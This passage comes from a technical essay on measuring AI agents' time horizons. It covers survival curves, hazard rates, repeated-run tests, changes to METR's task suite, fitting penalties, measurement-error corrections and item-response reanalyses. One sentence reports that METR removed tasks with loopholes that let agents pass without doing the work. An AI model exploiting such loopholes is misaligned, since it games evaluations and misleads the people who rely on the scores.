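On the decay curve, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the median. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that would be 19 minutes, while METR's fit gave 15. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise. For six agents, the decay curve seemed to fit about as well as METR's with one parameter instead of two, though Ord did not test the fits formally.

If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the median, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. Errors in the human completion times flatten the fitted curve, which may explain some of the difference.

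Tasks made of countable steps fit the hypothesis better. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the success rate fell geometrically with the number of steps in 10,664 runs by nine AI models. The fall was steepest on a cipher task, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it.

People did not fit the hypothesis. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate therefore predicts 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. The curve also pools people of different ability, and the most able people may account for most of the successes at 12 hours.

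The web edition of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* adds that halving the hazard rate throughout a task doubles the horizon at every success rate, even if the hazard rate is not constant. METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, as they would if progress had halved the hazard rate throughout tasks about every seven months. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because both horizons come from the same two-parameter fit.

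### Weibull curves and the 99% horizon

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve, one of the four that Crump fitted to the dioxin data. It adds a shape *k*:

probability of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. When *k* is above 1, the rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for ageing machines. When *k* is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. With a *k* of 0.7, the rate halves between minute 10 and minute 100.

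Early in 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents. These fits changed Ord's mind, and that February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents probably do not have a half-life. Ord was persuaded because every agent's shape was significantly below 1. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. But the agents had all attempted the same tasks, so anything peculiar about those tasks would have affected all of them.

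For a given median, a lower shape means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the median and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose a person with a shape of 0.37 and an agent with a shape of 0.6 both have a two-hour median. On 16-hour tasks, the person succeeds 22% of the time and the agent 9%. On 15-minute tasks, the person succeeds 73% of the time and the agent 82%.

The table gives horizons as multiples of the median for three curves. The logistic curve has a slope of 1 per unit of natural logarithm, or 0.69 per doubling, which is close to METR's figure for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent. Survival analysts call this curve log-logistic because it is logistic in the logarithm of time.

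| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Log-logistic, slope 1 | Weibull, shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1/999 | 1/11,400 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/99 | 1/423 |
| 95% | 1/14 | 1/19 | 1/41 |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 1/9 | 1/15 |
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1/4 | 1/5.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 99 | 15 |

For an agent with a two-hour median, the 99% horizon is 104 seconds with a constant rate, 73 seconds on the log-logistic curve and 17 seconds on the Weibull curve, so the Weibull gives the most cautious estimate. For the 1% horizon, the constant rate gives the most cautious estimate, at 13 hours, compared with 30 hours on the Weibull curve and 198 hours on the log-logistic curve.

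The curves also imply different waits for reliable agents. With a constant rate, each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) divides the horizon by ten. Agents need about two years to regain the lost length if horizons double every seven months, and about one year at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. On the Weibull curve, each nine divides the horizon by 27, and the waits are 33 and 17 months.

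Hamilton's log-logistic fits were only slightly better than the Weibull ones. Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curves give a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curves do. This gap is wider than in the table partly because many of the Weibull shape parameters were below 0.7. With a shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon is 1/1,160 of the median. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible a priori, but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

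The choice of curve matters much less near the median. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential decay and METR's curve to results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles solved by programming. Both fits gave similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of AI models.

### How mixed tasks imitate a falling risk

Ord's 2025 paper had already mentioned, in a footnote, another way to get a shape parameter below 1. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human work. If so, the success curve is an average of many decay curves, which falls more slowly at long lengths than a single decay curve would.

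Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. An agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard tasks and eight hours on the easy ones, and its hazard rate is constant within each task.

| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks, one run | All tasks, two successes in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 36% |
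| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 25% |
| 8 hours | under 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

The success rate over all tasks drops by 42% in the first hour, but by only about 8% per hour between four and eight hours. The decline slows because nearly all of the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones. An analyst who saw only the fourth column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

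In November 2026 Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, worked out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* how far this ambiguity extends. The simplest case is a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. If each task has a constant hazard rate, and the rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*, the average success rate at length *t* is exactly

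1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

This is METR's curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling. Every shallower log-logistic curve and every Weibull curve with a shape below 1 is also a mixture of constant rates. An agent's slope is 0.69 or less exactly when its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its median, so anyone can check this from those two values.

Rising hazard rates can produce the same curves. Mixing easy and hard tasks can only flatten a curve, so the Weibull shape within tasks is at least as large as the shape fitted to the whole curve, with no upper limit. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant rate on tasks of varying difficulty, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for any leading agent. Testing more tasks would not resolve the ambiguity, because it remains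 even when the curve is measured perfectly.

The cause matters to someone deciding whether to trust an agent that is already six hours into a job, or whether agents need to get better at recovering from mistakes. Someone who only wants the chance of success on a randomly chosen task can read it from the curve without knowing the cause.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs can separate the two explanations under certain assumptions. In the table above, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs on a one-hour task is 45%, the same as the chance of succeeding in one run on a two-hour task. This match continues down the table, so the last column is the column before it moved up one row.

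This happens because running a task twice accumulates risk like running a longer task once. Let *z* stand for the difficulty of a task, and suppose that

success in one run = 2^(−*z* × *t*^*k*)

If the runs are independent once the difficulty is fixed, the chance of two successes is the square of this:

success in both runs = 2^(−2*z* × *t*^*k*) = 2^(−*z* × (2^(1/*k*) × *t*)^*k*)

The right-hand side is the chance of success in one run on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. Since this holds for every difficulty, it also holds for the average over all tasks. The curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary success curve moved by 1/*k* doublings. A constant rate moves it by one doubling, a falling rate by more than one, and a rising rate by less than one. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, the curve would not move.

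Zhao measured this shift in METR's two public data releases. For agents with horizons of at least 100 minutes, it was 0.24 to 0.45 doublings in the first release and 0.36 to 0.74 in the second. The 95% interval was entirely below one doubling for all five such agents in the first release and for nine of the ten in the second. No agent in any version of the analysis had an interval entirely above one doubling, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that risk falls within a task and, taken at face value, suggest that it rises. Another 2026 paper, anonymous while under review, estimated the spread of task difficulty differently and also found shapes above 1.

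The result for the second release is fragile. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, the number of intervals below one doubling fell from nine of ten to none in the second release and from five of five to three in the first. Runs launched together may also share a fault, such as a broken server, which would make their outcomes agree too often and the calculated shift too small. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, all five intervals in the first release stayed below one doubling. Only five agents in the second release had enough such pairs, and three of their intervals were below one doubling. The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

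### The same steps inside a longer task

Even a precise shift would describe the risk within a task only if the first hour of an eight-hour task were as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Analysts usually cannot test it with METR's data, because each task has one length and each run is scored only at the end. They can draw a single survival curve through the results as long as success falls with length, whatever happened early in the long tasks.

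Zhao tested the assumption on arithmetic chains. The AI model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain are identical to a 24-step chain, so any difference in accuracy on them must come from the task being longer. Each of four experiments used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length.

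The prefix assumption failed in all four experiments. In the pilot, the open AI model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. The differences were 14.0 and 12.8 points in the second experiment, which used two settings for the randomness of the output, and 9.5 points in the third. In the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 points less often when the chain continued to step 96.

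The third experiment also measured the effect of each cause separately. Lengthening the lists while still asking for 24 results accounted for 11.5 points. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 added 1.3, which is within the noise, and an extra sentence in some prompts accounted for the remaining −3.3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that an AI model reads) to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the effect, and asking for more results clearly mattered too.

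The hazard rate also rose within the runs. If it had been constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would have been the square of the chance of completing the first 24. Averaged over the chains, Qwen3-8B's actual success rate was 50 to 63 percentage points below that. This comparison uses two stages of the same runs, so it does not need the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. Dividing up long tasks may therefore help, provided someone can check the intermediate result.

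These were two small AI models doing arithmetic, not agents writing software. But if METR's longer tasks also start with longer instructions or more files to read, they are harder from the first minute. The shift in METR's data would then look like a rising hazard rate even if the rate were constant within every task. Testers could check this by building short and long versions of some tasks, with the same beginning, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

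### Four successes in four runs

Repeated runs can also be used to estimate how long a task can be if the agent must succeed every time. According to Zhao, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría fitted curves to the chance that four runs on one task all succeed. The task length at which this chance is 50% was shorter than the ordinary horizon by an average factor of 2.33 in METR's first release and 2.39 in the second. A reduction of this size would shorten a two-hour horizon to about 51 minutes.

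If every task of a given length were equally hard for the agent, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs at the length where a single run succeeds 84% of the time. With a slope of 0.7 per doubling, that length is about five times shorter than the median-success length. The actual factor is smaller because an agent's runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome.

The same pattern appears in results that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites from τ-bench, which tests agents that use software tools while interacting with a user. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If the attempts were independent and each had a 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends reporting this gap as a sign of conditions that the runs share, such as task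 difficulty or prompt wording.

With only a few runs, raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates the chance of four successes on average. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of six, this method gives 48%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is the share of possible sets of four runs that contain only successes. Here, that is five of 15 sets, or 33%.

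The factor of 2.3 to 2.4 applies to repeating one task, where runs tend to agree. For four unrelated tasks that must all succeed, the factor is about five, because success on one task does little to predict success on the next. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing all four if each takes a human about 23 minutes.

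## 2026: how estimates changed as agents outgrew the task suite

By the end of 2025 the strongest agents were passing many of METR's longest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate their time horizons. METR responded in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work.

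| Agent and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, suite 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, suite 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12.5 |

The interval in the first row differs slightly from the one METR first published. The additional long tasks greatly narrowed the interval for the Opus 4.5 agent. Three weeks later, METR measured the Opus 4.6 agent, and its interval was as wide as the Opus 4.5 agent's had been before the tasks were added.

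Suite 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would pass about 31% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite had no tasks that such an agent would almost always fail. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which the Opus 4.6 agent solved 14 at least once and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

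### What a change of tasks does to the trend

The new suite also changed the estimated horizons of older agents. The estimate for the agent built on GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimates for two GPT-4 agents fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for early agents and rose for recent ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it still used the old horizons for the three earliest agents.

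METR changed the software that runs the agents when it changed the tasks, so it tested five agents on the original tasks with both versions of the software. The Opus 4.5 agent's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, and the o3 agent's was 94 and 78. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

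In March 2026 a researcher named Barry tested the assumptions behind the horizons in a note for METR, and concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. About 15% of suite 1.1 is public, including all five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Removing the public tasks reduced the Opus 4.6 agent's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other agents' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. Nearly all of this drop of almost five hours came from the five RE-Bench problems. On four of them, the Opus 4.5 agent had succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time, and the Opus 4.6 agent succeeded between 86 and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were genuine, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems.

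### The penalty on steep slopes

METR meant to choose the horizon and slope that made the results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, however, its software maximised a different quantity:

10 × weighted log-likelihood − β²

The second term penalises steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. It does not penalise the intercept, so the expected number of successes still matches the observed number. Each curve therefore pivots around the middle of the data, and a horizon shifts more the further it is from there.

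Suppose a penalty makes the slopes for the two example agents from earlier sections 10% shallower. One agent has a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, close to the middle of its task lengths, and its horizon rises by about two minutes. The other passed 95 of its 100 tasks, and its fitted horizon, already far beyond the longest task, rises from 176 hours to about 255 hours.

In METR's results, the penalty had tended to lower the medians of weak agents and raise those of strong ones. Removing it reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also lowered 80% horizons for agents of all abilities. METR's current software still includes it, but multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

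### Failures on very short tasks

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures have a large influence on the fit. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 if the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, but by 6.9 if it gives the agent a 99.9% chance. Maximizing the likelihood therefore produces a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks. A shallower curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks, but the suite has no very long tasks to test that prediction.

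Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve for the Opus 4.6 agent. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the median horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65 per doubling. No other agent's median fell substantially, probably because the others had failed more long tasks, and those failures constrained the curve at long task lengths.

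### Other curves, and one slope for all agents

Barry then tried alternatives that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The Cauchy curve has much thicker tails than the logistic. With the same median and 80% horizon, it predicts about 95% success where the logistic predicts 99.9%. Other fits minimised squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, which limits how much any one failure can affect the fit. Several methods used no fixed formula for the curve, such as a running average over tasks within a factor of two in length. Barry also tried the Weibull survival curve and a model in which an agent's runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome.

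The simplest alternative keeps the logistic curve but gives every agent the same slope. This lowered the Opus 4.6 agent's 50% horizon to about 8.4 hours and raised its 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 35 minutes. Across all reasonable alternatives, recent agents' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, Barry left out all of one agent's runs on one task family, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Barry repeated this for every family and agent and averaged each method's prediction errors. Whole families were left out so that a method couldn't score well just because it had been fitted to nearly identical tasks. The shared slope had the smallest error, whether measured by squared error or by log-likelihood. Barry had arrived at it by pulling each agent's slope towards the average,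 whereas METR's original penalty pulled the slopes towards zero. The predictions kept improving as the pull towards the average grew stronger.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result with a stricter set of 12 measures, made up of four scores under three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores evaluate a horizon directly. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for each failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for each success on a longer one, so that the true horizon has the lowest average penalty. For the median, both penalties are 0.5. The shared slope did better on 11 of the 12 measures. The exception was the score for the median with all tasks weighted equally, so the evidence that a shared slope improves the median is less consistent than the overall result suggests.

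A shared slope predicts better because one agent's results give only a rough estimate of its slope. In the worked example with 100 tasks, the standard error was 19% of the slope. Toxicologists make the same assumption when they compare a drug sample with a standard preparation, because otherwise the ratio of the two doses would depend on the death rate at which they measured it. For agents, a shared slope makes the ratio between two agents' horizons the same at every success rate. It also makes every agent's 80% horizon the same fraction of its median, about a fifth in Barry's fit, so a separate chart of 80% horizons would add no information.

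Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting the line bend, with the same bend for all agents. METR had earlier fitted a separate flexible curve to each agent, but these curves did not predict better than the shared straight line. The shared bend follows the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. It mainly affects agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates are outside METR's original 95% intervals. The flat stretch may also help explain why the GPT-4 horizons, at 3 to 9 minutes, changed so much between suites.

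### A ceiling on success

Entomologists have a standard remedy for deaths that have nothing to do with the dose. Some insects die during any experiment, even without insecticide. In 1925 the American entomologist W. S. Abbott published a correction with the same formula as the extra risk used for benchmark doses. The background risk in it is the death rate in an untreated control group. For an agent, failures on trivially short tasks play the part of deaths in the control group. If an agent fails 2% of tasks however short they are, its ceiling is 98%. When it succeeds on 49% of four-hour tasks, its corrected success rate is 49 / 98, or 50%. An analyst can also put the ceiling, *c*, into the curve before fitting it:

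probability of success = *c* / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

With a ceiling, *h* is the length at which an agent reaches half of its maximum success rate. The 50% horizon is slightly shorter.

Ignoring a ceiling can bias the median in either direction. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 95%, a slope of 0.63 and an *h* of 16 hours. Its true 50% and 80% horizons are 14.3 and 2.5 hours. An ordinary logistic curve, fitted to very many tasks at the five lengths of the worked example, would estimate them at 17.6 and 1.8 hours. If *h* were one hour, the ordinary curve would give a median of 50 minutes instead of the correct 53. The error is therefore largest for agents whose median is near the length of the suite's longest tasks.

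Barry used a ceiling of 99.5%, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. This ceiling lowered the Opus 4.6 agent's median by only about 6%. But the right ceiling is hard to establish. Suite 1.1 has 66 tasks lasting a few seconds, and by the rule of three, even a perfect record on 66 unrelated tasks is compatible with a failure rate as high as 4.5%. A better estimate would require many more short tasks, and testers would have to check whether faulty tasks caused any failures. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing 99% horizons.

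### Doses measured with error

All of these curves treat task lengths as exact. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. The factor is about 1.6 for the geometric mean of four people's times and about 4 for experts' estimates. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in suite 1.1 had measured times.

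The effect of a mismeasured dose depends on how the error arises, as Joseph Berkson, who championed the logit, explained in 1950. If an experimenter sets a nominal dose and the real doses scatter around it, a straight-line fit still gives the right slope on average. If measurements scatter around a fixed real dose, the fitted slope is too shallow. Human times are measurements, so they have the second kind of error.

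In a straight-line fit, measurement error shrinks the slope by the error's share of the variance in the measured values. If the true lengths are spread as in the worked example, this share is about 4% when four people have timed every task and 22% when every length is an expert's estimate. The slope of a logistic fit would shrink too, though by somewhat different amounts. The longest measured lengths are also more likely to be too long than too short, because an overestimate can put a task at the top of the list. Both effects raise the medians of the strongest agents, and the shallower slope lowers 80% horizons.

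As a simple check, Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent agents' medians fell by 10 to 15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons were not mainly due to gross overestimates of the longest tasks.

The second check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the unknown errors from the task lengths, but an analyst can add more errors of the same kind and see what happens. Let λ be the amount of added noise, measured as a multiple of the error variance already in the data. Barry multiplied the task lengths by random errors, refitted the success curve, and repeated this 200 times at each level of λ. The average results followed a curve of the form

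horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(*k*λ)

The original data correspond to λ = 0. At λ = −1 the added noise would cancel the existing noise, so the estimate for error-free lengths is the observed horizon multiplied by e^(−*k*). For the Opus 4.6 agent, *k* was about 0.45. Doubling the error variance would lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average, and removing the error would shorten it by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

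The table shows the adjustment for four curves. The unadjusted values are approximate because they are worked back from rounded percentages.

| Curve for the Opus 4.6 agent | 50% horizon | Adjusted | 80% horizon | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
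| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The adjustment brings the medians much closer together, mainly because it hardly changes the shared-slope median. That fit estimates one slope from all the agents, so errors in a few long tasks affect the slope less. When Barry used only the private tasks, the four adjusted medians ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. A series of defensible choices can therefore move the estimate from 12 hours to the bottom of its 95% interval.

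The SIMEX figures are very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contained, the central 95% of the simulated horizons ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Overall, Barry judged that errors in task length make the strongest agents' medians too long, and that correcting them would reduce the medians by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% was possible. The 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, with a range from 0 to 50%. SIMEX also extrapolates beyond the data, as toxicologists do at low doses, so the result depends on the curve used to extrapolate. A straight line through the average horizons at λ = 0 and λ = 1 would put the Opus 4.6 agent's error-free horizon at about 5 hours instead of 7 hours 38 minutes.

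### People who gave up

Barry did not account for people who failed to complete a task. ErnestScribbler accounted for them in the November 2026 reanalysis of METR's human times, and this correction works in the opposite direction.

Survival analysts call someone "censored" if they leave a study before the event being studied happens. Suppose one person completes a task in two hours and another gives up after four. METR's method sets the task's length at two hours. If the second person would eventually have finished, we know only that their time was more than four hours. With Barry's estimate of the spread between people, the most likely typical time for the task is then 3.8 hours. Dividing the successful time by the success rate, as METR did in its July 2025 study, gives a similar answer of four hours.

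Raising the SIMEX estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes for the Opus 4.6 agent by the 28 to 47% that ErnestScribbler found gives 9.8 to 11.2 hours, which is close to the original 12. This calculation is crude because the two corrections come from separate analyses and may interact. But applying only one of them could make the estimate worse.

ErnestScribbler's finding that uncertain human times widen the intervals by only 14% is consistent with Barry's much larger SIMEX adjustment. The 14% measures how much random errors scatter the estimates, while SIMEX is meant to estimate how far those errors shift them in one direction. The two analyses give similar figures for the spread between people, a factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler and an implied 2.2 from Barry.

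ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If so, long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and the trend would look too slow. For example, suppose horizons appear to grow from 8 minutes to 8 hours, which is 5.9 doublings. If a typical person would need twice as long on the eight-hour tasks but no longer on the eight-minute ones, the true growth is 6.9 doublings and the doubling time is 14% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

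### The November 2026 suite

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced a suite with far longer tasks than suite 1.1, so it can again include work that the strongest agents usually fail. The appendices to their study cover how METR estimated task difficulty and diagnosed problems with the time horizons. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had urged readers to interpret horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as suites grew to include longer tasks. They saw no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

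The drawback of the longer tasks is that most of the suite's human times are estimates. By Barry's figures, an expert's estimate has about seven times the error variance of an average over four people. Those figures come from tasks that people had also completed, and estimates for work lasting weeks may well be worse. If experts tend to misjudge such work in the same direction, adding more tasks will not correct the error.

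Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is between the suite 1.1 estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. The move to suite 1.1 had changed the estimate for the period since 2023 by 34 days with no change in the agents' abilities.

Human time may also be a less suitable measure for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a team can divide a month-long software project into parts but can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If an agent could divide a project this way, its chance of finishing would depend less on the project's total length and more on how well it divided the work and completed each part. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

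The November update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When every attempt at a kind of task fails, the results can put an upper limit on the horizon for that kind of work, but testers would need easier versions to estimate the horizon itself.

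## 2026: allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty

METR's curve gives an agent the same chance of success on every two-hour task, but in METR's repeated runs, agents always passed some tasks near their horizon and always failed others. In 2026, several statisticians estimated how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and how accounting for this affects the horizons.

### Difficulty as something to estimate

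The 2026 work mainly used item-response models, which also underlie the adaptive tests described earlier. In METR's curve, a task's difficulty depends only on its length. An item-response model instead estimates every agent's ability and every task's difficulty together, from the record of which agents passed which tasks. If agents that pass most one-hour tasks fail a particular one, its estimated difficulty will be above the average for its length.

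Toxicologists have long used a related idea for litters. In 1975 D. A. Williams, who later proposed the likelihood-ratio interval for a median dose, gave each litter its own probability of harm, which varied around the average for the dose. For agents, the idea applies to tasks in a family and to repeated runs on one task. Unlike a litter, which receives one dose of one poison, every agent can attempt the same tasks, so evaluators can distinguish a hard task from a weak agent.

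Abilities and difficulties have no natural unit, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. To express them in hours, an analyst has to relate difficulty to human time. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated difficulties for METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks from AI models' results alone, then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the human times. A straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. They used that line to infer human times for untimed tasks, and found that horizons doubled about every six months.

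The 81% is high largely because task lengths vary so widely. If lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 16 hours, the unexplained 19% of the variance still corresponds to a standard deviation of a factor of four in task length. Liu and colleagues also counted a task as passed if at least half of its repeated runs succeeded, so four successes in eight runs counted the same as eight. They also dropped tasks from one cybersecurity benchmark if no AI model had solved them, because such results put no upper limit on the difficulty.

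### Typical and marginal success

When tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, "80% success at one hour" can refer to either typical or marginal success. Typical success is the agent's chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. Marginal success is the agent's average chance over all tasks of that length.

Suppose an agent's median-success task length is two hours, and its log-odds of success on tasks of average difficulty fall by 1.2 each time the length doubles. At each length, a third of the tasks are of average difficulty, a third are as hard as average tasks eight times as long, and a third are as easy as average tasks one-eighth as long.

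| Task length | Easy third | Average third (typical success) | Hard third | All tasks (marginal success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 99.9% | 97% | 44% | 80% |
| 54 minutes | 99% | 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 97% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 4 hours 27 minutes | 90% | 20% | 0.7% | 37% |

At two hours, the easy tasks raise the average success rate as much as the hard ones lower it, so typical and marginal success are both 50%. At 54 minutes, the agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty. The easy tasks can raise that by at most 20 percentage points, while the hard ones lower it by 70, so the marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one, at 17 minutes. At low success rates the difference reverses, and the marginal 20% horizon is almost 14 hours, compared with a typical one of four and a half.

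For a probit curve and normally distributed difficulties, the relationship is exact. Let *s* describe how gradually success falls with length on tasks of average difficulty, and let *d* be the standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of equal length, both measured in doublings. Then

typical success = Φ((log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) / *s*)

marginal success = Φ((log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) / √(*s*² + *d*²))

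The two variances add, so the marginal curve is shallower but crosses 50% at the same length. The horizons at all other success rates move further from the median.

The agreement at 50% depends on the easy and hard tasks balancing each other. If a tenth of the two-hour tasks were impossible and the rest stayed as they are, marginal success at two hours would be 45%. Faulty tasks lower marginal success in this way but would have little effect on typical success.

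### Moss's reanalysis and the replies

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item-response model to the results from suite 1.1. In this model, average difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, but each task could depart from that line. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder was as hard as an average task 22 times as long.

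Assuming that METR had calculated typical horizons, Moss concluded that its 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. The table gives the figures for two agents. Those for the Opus 4.5 agent come from METR's Thomas Kwa, who read Moss's values off a chart.

| 80% horizon | METR | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | about 110 minutes | about 5 minutes |

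Kwa replied in the comments on Moss's essay that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it has no typical task. When METR fits the curve, the results near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, hard or easy. Barry, the statistician who later wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, agreed. A model that estimates separate difficulties has to average over them afterwards, but a plain logistic fit absorbs the variation into its slope.

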